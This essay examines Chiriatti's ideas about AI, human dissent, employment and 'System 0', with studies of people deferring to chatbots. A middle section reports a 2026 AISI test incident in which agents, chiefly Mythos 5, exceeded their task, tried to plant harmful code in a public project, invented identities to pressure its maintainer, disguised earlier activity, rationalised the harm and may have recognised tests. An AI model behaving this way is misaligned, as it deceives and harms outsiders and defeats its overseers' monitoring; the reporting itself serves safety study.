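Chiriatti does not propose that customers bear all the responsibility, though Lenovo would benefit from such a rule. In the essay he writes that technical complexity should not excuse those who designed and implemented a system.

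Chiriatti's most useful idea in the interview is that the point is "who has the authority to disagree", not whether AI is right more often than a person. He says that where an organization does not accept human dissent, AI has stopped supporting people and governs them. Suppose a loan officer may overrule a credit score, but has to justify each exception in writing and takes the blame if the borrower defaults. The officer will soon stop overruling the score, which will then determine who gets a loan even though the officer still formally makes every decision.

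This authority has a cost that Chiriatti passes over. If the system really is right more often, many of the officer's exceptions will be mistakes, and their share will grow as the system improves. An organization that wants dissent has to put up with some of these mistakes, or find out in which cases its staff know something that the system does not. (Whether people check AI's answers at all when they are free to do so is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

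### Which work stays human

Chiriatti drew conclusions about employment in a statement to the labor committee of Italy's lower house on March 21, 2024, part of Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2024). He said that people can automate work that follows rules, and can use AI where there are no rules but plenty of data. Where there are neither, only humans can invent and create. He expected machines to take over transactions and people to keep relationships, above all in health and care. He considered looking another person in the eye the essence of human skill, and said that machines would never be able to do work that depends on relationships. He added that the number of jobs will not fall if people manage the change carefully.

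The word "never" is hard to reconcile with his 2020 paper with Floridi, which set no limit on what AI can do. Decoupling implies that a machine might do care work well without feeling anything. In the 2026 interview he gave a better reason, which is that simulated empathy gets us used to interaction without reciprocity. A patient may want a nurse who knows what pain is, even if a machine's words would be just as comforting. That is a claim about what people value, so better machines wouldn't refute it. But the future of these jobs then depends on whether patients, insurers and governments will pay for a human when a machine costs less.

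### Does AI have only the goals people give it?

This argument assumes that people set AI's goals. "AI does not operate with an autonomous goal, we set it," Chiriatti writes in the essay. He made the same claim in a short manifesto, Ninja Marketing's *Manifesto dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, written with the manager Nicola Intini, Corrado La Forgia of the industry federation Federmeccanica and the digital skills expert Paola Liberace. They wrote that people still judge what the machine produces, so that people work less with their hands and more with their heads.

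The manifesto is undated, but it cannot be older than October 2021, because Chiriatti signed it as chief technology officer of Lenovo Italia. Its use of GPT-3 as the example of a text generator suggests a date around 2022. The four authors asked GPT-3 what a manifesto on AI should contain. The generated answer was that the end does not justify the means, and that such a manifesto should cover the rights and duties of machines. The authors printed this answer but gave machines neither rights nor duties. They limited their claims to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific fields, and set aside general AI, which they thought possible but beyond the horizon they were considering.

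An incident in July 2026 challenged the claim about goals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

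Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it acted as it did to complete the task. People had set that task, so the incident partly supports Chiriatti's claim that people set AI's goals. But the agent came up with the intermediate goals itself, including winning over a stranger who had nothing to do with the test, and those goals were the dangerous part. The claim is therefore false for much of what an agent may do to complete its task.

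AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. "Alignment" here means that a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), gives the full technical account. The researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before the worst episode, added facts to it, and let the model continue while another program simulated the outside world's responses. Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack in all 25 trials when 16 added facts indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 further trials.

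Mythos 5 often justified its conduct by saying that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it saw signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid justification from several models, and every one favored a conclusion that let the work continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that help to complete a task, whether or not the evidence supports them. If so, Mythos 5 had acquired a tendency that nobody chose to give it. The researchers had no access to the details of its training, so this remains a hypothesis.

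More than one model behaved this way. The researchers ran 100 simulated scenarios several times with each of eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1% of runs, but they also recognized more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether these models behaved better or were just better at spotting the test. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, an unusual setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the safeguards that come with the company's general-release models.

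### Aims without a mind

Saying that the agent was trying to get the protected data helps a supervisor predict that it will look for another route when something blocks the first. The agent behaved this way when someone publicly challenged its code, editing its earlier activity to look harmless. One can also describe the incident without mentioning aims, by saying that the model computed probabilities for the next piece of text and other software carried out the commands in that text. But that description fits the 112 uneventful runs just as well, so it doesn't help a supervisor predict what the agent will do.

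We can therefore describe the agent as having aims without anthropomorphizing it, because Floridi's notion of agency already allows a system to pursue a goal without a mind. Chiriatti can accept this and still deny that the agent was conscious. But he can't treat AI as merely executing instructions, at least when predicting what an agent will do.

Words for beliefs and motives need more care, and Chiriatti's warning about borrowed words applies well to them. We would call a person callous or self-deceiving for saying that an act would hurt someone and then doing it anyway, but those words may not fit Mythos 5. It gave its answer and carried out its actions in separate trials, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long tasks, so there may have been no settled belief behind both. The researchers put the phrase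 "motivated reasoning" in quotation marks and say that the motivation, most likely to complete the task, is difficult to analyze.

Responsibility still lies with the organisations that built and ran the agents, not with the machine. AISI had given the agents open internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI acknowledged all this, admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models became more capable, and informed the people affected. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised the design of its tests. Anthropic, which trained the model, shares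 responsibility for how it behaved. This division follows Chiriatti's principle that whoever defines the task and whoever builds the system must both answer for the result.

The incident raises the standard of care. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated conduct of this extent and severity, which was a partial excuse in July 2026. An organization that now gives a similar agent the same freedom will not have that excuse.

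It also makes judging the output harder for people than Chiriatti's manifesto implies. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, an automated monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Chiriatti warned in his essay against believing that an AI system can explain "how it decided". A supervisor who follows that advice has to check what an agent did, and to whom, rather than rely on the reasons it gave.

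## Can people keep their own judgment when AI filters what they see?

Floridi and Chiriatti ended their 2020 paper with advice for a world in which machines produce good text at almost no cost. They expected writers to move from cut and paste to "prompt & collate", writing good prompts and combining the best results, as *The Guardian*'s editors did with GPT-3's essays. Readers would often not know whether a person or a machine had written a text, and would mostly not mind. They also expected a flood of worthless text, along with advertising and disinformation that software could adapt to each reader's tastes. People would therefore have to become "even more intelligent and critical". It might also help to mark the machine's contribution, as restorers mark the gaps they fill in an ancient vase.

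This advice suits a text that readers can examine. It is less useful when AI decides which texts, restaurants or job candidates a person sees, because nobody can inspect or label an option that never appears. Since 2024, Chiriatti and several co-authors have written about this problem under the name System 0.

### System 0

The name "System 0" builds on the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and people use it to recognize a face or drive a familiar route. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it to solve an equation or plan a trip. System 0 is AI that selects and frames information before people apply either kind of thinking to it.

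Riva and Chiriatti (2024), in *AI Is Changing the Way We Think*, give the example of choosing a restaurant. When a user looks for somewhere to have dinner, an app draws up a list based on where they have eaten before and how much they tend to spend. The user's System 1 responds to the photos, while System 2 weighs up reviews and prices. The user then picks a place, which the app can use to draw up the next list. The user has made a real choice, but only from the app's list, and neither System 1 nor System 2 considered the restaurants missing from it.

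Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University in Milan, recalls in *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* (Communications of the ACM) that he and a colleague both opened Google Maps while planning dinner in Los Angeles and saw very different restaurants.

Chiriatti seems to have been the first to propose System 0. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) credit him with introducing it in 2021, the year of his book, although their references include nothing he published that year. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) presented the idea in a short comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*. They proposed that the AI systems a person deals with make up a "distinct psychological system". They chose the zero because this layer lies beneath Systems 1 and 2 and shapes what reaches them.

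A later, longer paper, *System 0* by Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), argues that AI can count as an extension of the mind because people trust it, can rely on it and get results adapted to them. It also warns that AI may narrow people's thinking, and makes seven proposals for using it well. Some are broad, such as dividing tasks according to what people and machines each do best. The most concrete one recommends productive disagreement to counter sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users. For example, a manager who favors one supplier could ask an AI assistant for the best case against that supplier before signing. That might well improve the decision, but it would not reveal a better supplier that the assistant had never listed.

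### Do people check AI's answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when they are free to check an AI's answer or ignore it. Participants answered seven questions that are easy to get wrong by answering quickly. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o was available beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

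The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others could use one, and consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The people with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without one (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly. For the second experiment, the two chatbot columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice.

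| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| 2, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 2, 30 seconds | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| 3, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. By their count, this happened in 73% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. With rewards and feedback, people rejected 42% of the wrong answers instead of 20%. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. But when the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was still well below the 64% they managed on their own.

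The 73% probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was one that many people reach on their own, and people without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. Someone who had already thought of "10 cents" and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. Comparing chatbot users with people who had no chatbot measures the damage better, and that difference was about 14 percentage points in the first experiment.

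People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoy effortful thinking, were harder to mislead. Advice to be critical may therefore be least useful to the people who are most easily misled.

People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue samples. Each sample had dark and light cells, and the more common color determined whether the patient had the disease. Some participants also saw a label that supposedly came from an AI. The label was right for most images but always wrong for one type, in which 40% of the cells were one color and 60% the other. People who worked without the labels misjudged only about 6% of these images.

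In the second of three experiments, with 199 participants, people who saw the AI's labels misjudged 35% of these images. After the labels disappeared, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never seen them. They also made the same error on evenly split images, which the AI had never advised them on.

The third experiment, with 197 participants, found that practicing alone first didn't help. People who began without the AI misjudged 7% of the critical images, then 37% once its labels appeared. Those who began with the AI misjudged 37%, and still misjudged 33% after it was removed. Yet 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so knowing that a system makes mistakes was evidently not enough to stop people from copying them.

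The experiments didn't involve real patients, and people did the unassisted part soon after the assisted one, so the results can't show how long such a habit lasts. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up study, cites a case from practice in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. The study's own main finding, that a warning about AI error reduces the bias people pick up, is more encouraging for Chiriatti's advice.

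### Cognitive colonization

Ganapini, Chiriatti and their colleagues think the idea of cognitive surrender doesn't capture what is new about AI. People have always accepted a confident doctor's word without checking it, and they predict that Shaw and Nave would have found much the same with a confident human adviser. Shaw and Nave's participants also knew when they were consulting a chatbot. But much of the AI that people encounter has already sorted their search results or news before they ask it anything.

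The paper's name for the deeper danger is cognitive colonization, which means that AI builds goals set by outsiders into a person's own thinking without the person noticing. It has four conditions:

1. Integration: the person relies on the system out of habit and treats the resulting judgments as their own.
2. Outside direction: other people, such as the company that runs the system, set the goals that shape its output.
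3. Misalignment: the person would not endorse the output on reflection.
4. Opacity: the person cannot see those goals while using the system.

Suppose the restaurant app favors places that pay it a commission. After some years, the app's lists may have shaped much of a user's idea of a good restaurant, although the user thinks of it as personal taste and would object if they knew about the commissions. A calculator also does part of a person's thinking, but its maker doesn't profit from steering the user toward a particular answer.

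Ganapini and colleagues conclude that vigilance is not enough against colonization. People can refuse advice from an outside authority, but it is much harder to resist an influence that feels like their own preference. They say better regulation of the information environment would not be enough by itself either, and they do not say what would be.

This is awkward for Chiriatti, because his advice relies on people to judge what AI gives them. If a system has shaped a person's standards, its output will probably seem good by those standards. Marking the machine's part, as on the restored vase, would not help much either. A label on the restaurant list would tell users that software made it, which they already know.

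But Riva did notice the filter, just by looking at someone else's phone. Ganapini and colleagues themselves suggest studying System 0 by taking the AI away and observing what people can no longer do. Thinking harder about the list AI shows is not enough, but Chiriatti's advice can still work if being critical includes comparing the list with something AI did not select, such as another person's results or a decision made without AI.

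The evidence for colonization is also weaker than the paper suggests. It presents Vicente and Matute's result as a direct test because the bias persisted after the AI's advice stopped. But participants could see which advice came from the AI, most people in the third experiment noticed its mistakes, and no company's goals were involved. A bad human teacher would also leave lasting errors. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives the paper better support. Participants judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and a small bias grew when they interacted with an AI but not when they interacted with other people. This gives some reason to think that AI's influence differs from ordinary deference, though it doesn't show that participants absorbed anyone else's goals.

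### Part of the mind, but without understanding

Chiriatti's claim that AI understands nothing is compatible with his claim that it can become part of a person's mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the body can belong to a mind. Their example was Otto, who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. The notebook serves as his memory, although it understands nothing. Ganapini and colleagues explain that the zero in System 0 likewise means that AI may shape the conditions for thinking without doing any thinking itself. They call this contested and don't base any of their argument on it.

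But if a part of the mind need not understand anything, its lack of understanding is little evidence that the whole doesn't understand. Searle's critics made this reply about the man in the Chinese room, and Chiriatti can't easily accept the principle for Otto and reject it for the room.

Ganapini and colleagues have to explain how AI can colonize a mind that it is part of. They point out that System 1 also produces biases that people reject on reflection, and nobody calls that colonization. They say System 1 is different because it is located in the brain, which makes it native. AI can become fully integrated without becoming native, much as naturalized citizens are full citizens without being citizens by birth.

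This answer undermines the paper's own evidence. When Vicente and Matute took the AI away, the remaining bias was in the participants' brains, so by this definition it was native. The paper could instead define colonization by where a goal came from. But upbringing and advertising also give people goals that came from someone else, so the paper's argument would then depend on AI's goals being harder to see. Ganapini and colleagues argue that people can in principle inspect the agendas in their language and culture, but few people do so before making everyday choices such as where to eat.

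### Untested theory and lost skills

System 0 has had little direct testing. *Position* (2026), a paper sympathetic to the idea of AI as part of the self, finds the concept useful but describes it as a theoretical proposal that has not yet been directly validated by evidence. Ganapini and colleagues link it to a long list of earlier findings, but many of these have simpler explanations. For example, people who always navigate by GPS get lost more easily without it, but they may just be out of practice.

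Julian Jara-Ettinger, a cognitive scientist at Yale, argues in Communications of the ACM that if AI really is part of human cognition, taking it away should change people fundamentally, as losing System 2 or even writing would. He doubts that people who don't use ChatGPT are so different from those who do. He also notes that people have feared losing critical thinking with every new advance, and that this "hasn't quite happened".

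That history is a good reason to doubt predictions of a general decline, but particular skills do fade. Shaw and Nave cite a study of endoscopy in which doctors who had repeatedly relied on AI got worse at making diagnoses without it. Whether such a loss matters depends on what people still need the skill for. A driver who can no longer read a map is rarely in trouble, but a hospital that counts on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes needs them to be able to make a diagnosis themselves.

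### When deferring is the better choice

If AI is right more often than the person using it, accepting its answers without checking can be sensible. Shaw and Nave say themselves that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results bear this out. Let p be the share of questions that the chatbot gets right. If people treat its answers as they did in the first experiment, their own share of correct answers is

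0.71p + 0.315(1 − p)

This is higher than the 45.8% that people scored alone whenever p is above about 0.36, so participants did better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. For people who received rewards and feedback, the break-even point was about 0.53, because they scored higher alone than the other group did. A current model would get nearly all such questions right, so someone who copied its answers would outscore both groups.

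Medicine gives a more serious example. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works toward a diagnosis step by step, as doctors do. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to Park Jeong-min's *Microsoft Unveils Medical Diagnosis Tool MAI-DxO* (2026), several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the cost of each further test against what it might reveal. Park reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

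The physicians were generalists, and hospitals would normally give the hardest cases to specialists or a team, so the gap may be smaller in practice. It is still large enough to make overruling the system risky. If the 83% and 36% applied to the same cases, both the AI and the doctor would be right in at least 19% of them. Only the doctor would be right in at most 17%, and only the AI in at least 47%. When just one of them was right, it would be the AI at least 79% of the time.

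Chiriatti insists that people keep the authority to disagree with AI, but that does not answer the argument for deferring to it. A doctor can have the right to overrule the system and still be wise to use that right rarely. Even so, a hospital should preserve the right, because in up to 17% of these cases the doctor's diagnosis could be the only correct one.

But the authority does little good if doctors no longer form their own opinion, and Vicente and Matute's participants copied an AI's mistakes on a task they could easily do alone. A hospital could ask doctors to write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and tell them later which was right. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some support for the feedback, although it combined feedback with payment. Writing down a diagnosis first still needs testing, because nobody in these experiments had to commit to an answer before seeing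 the AI's. Microsoft has begun studies with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which would be a good place to try it.
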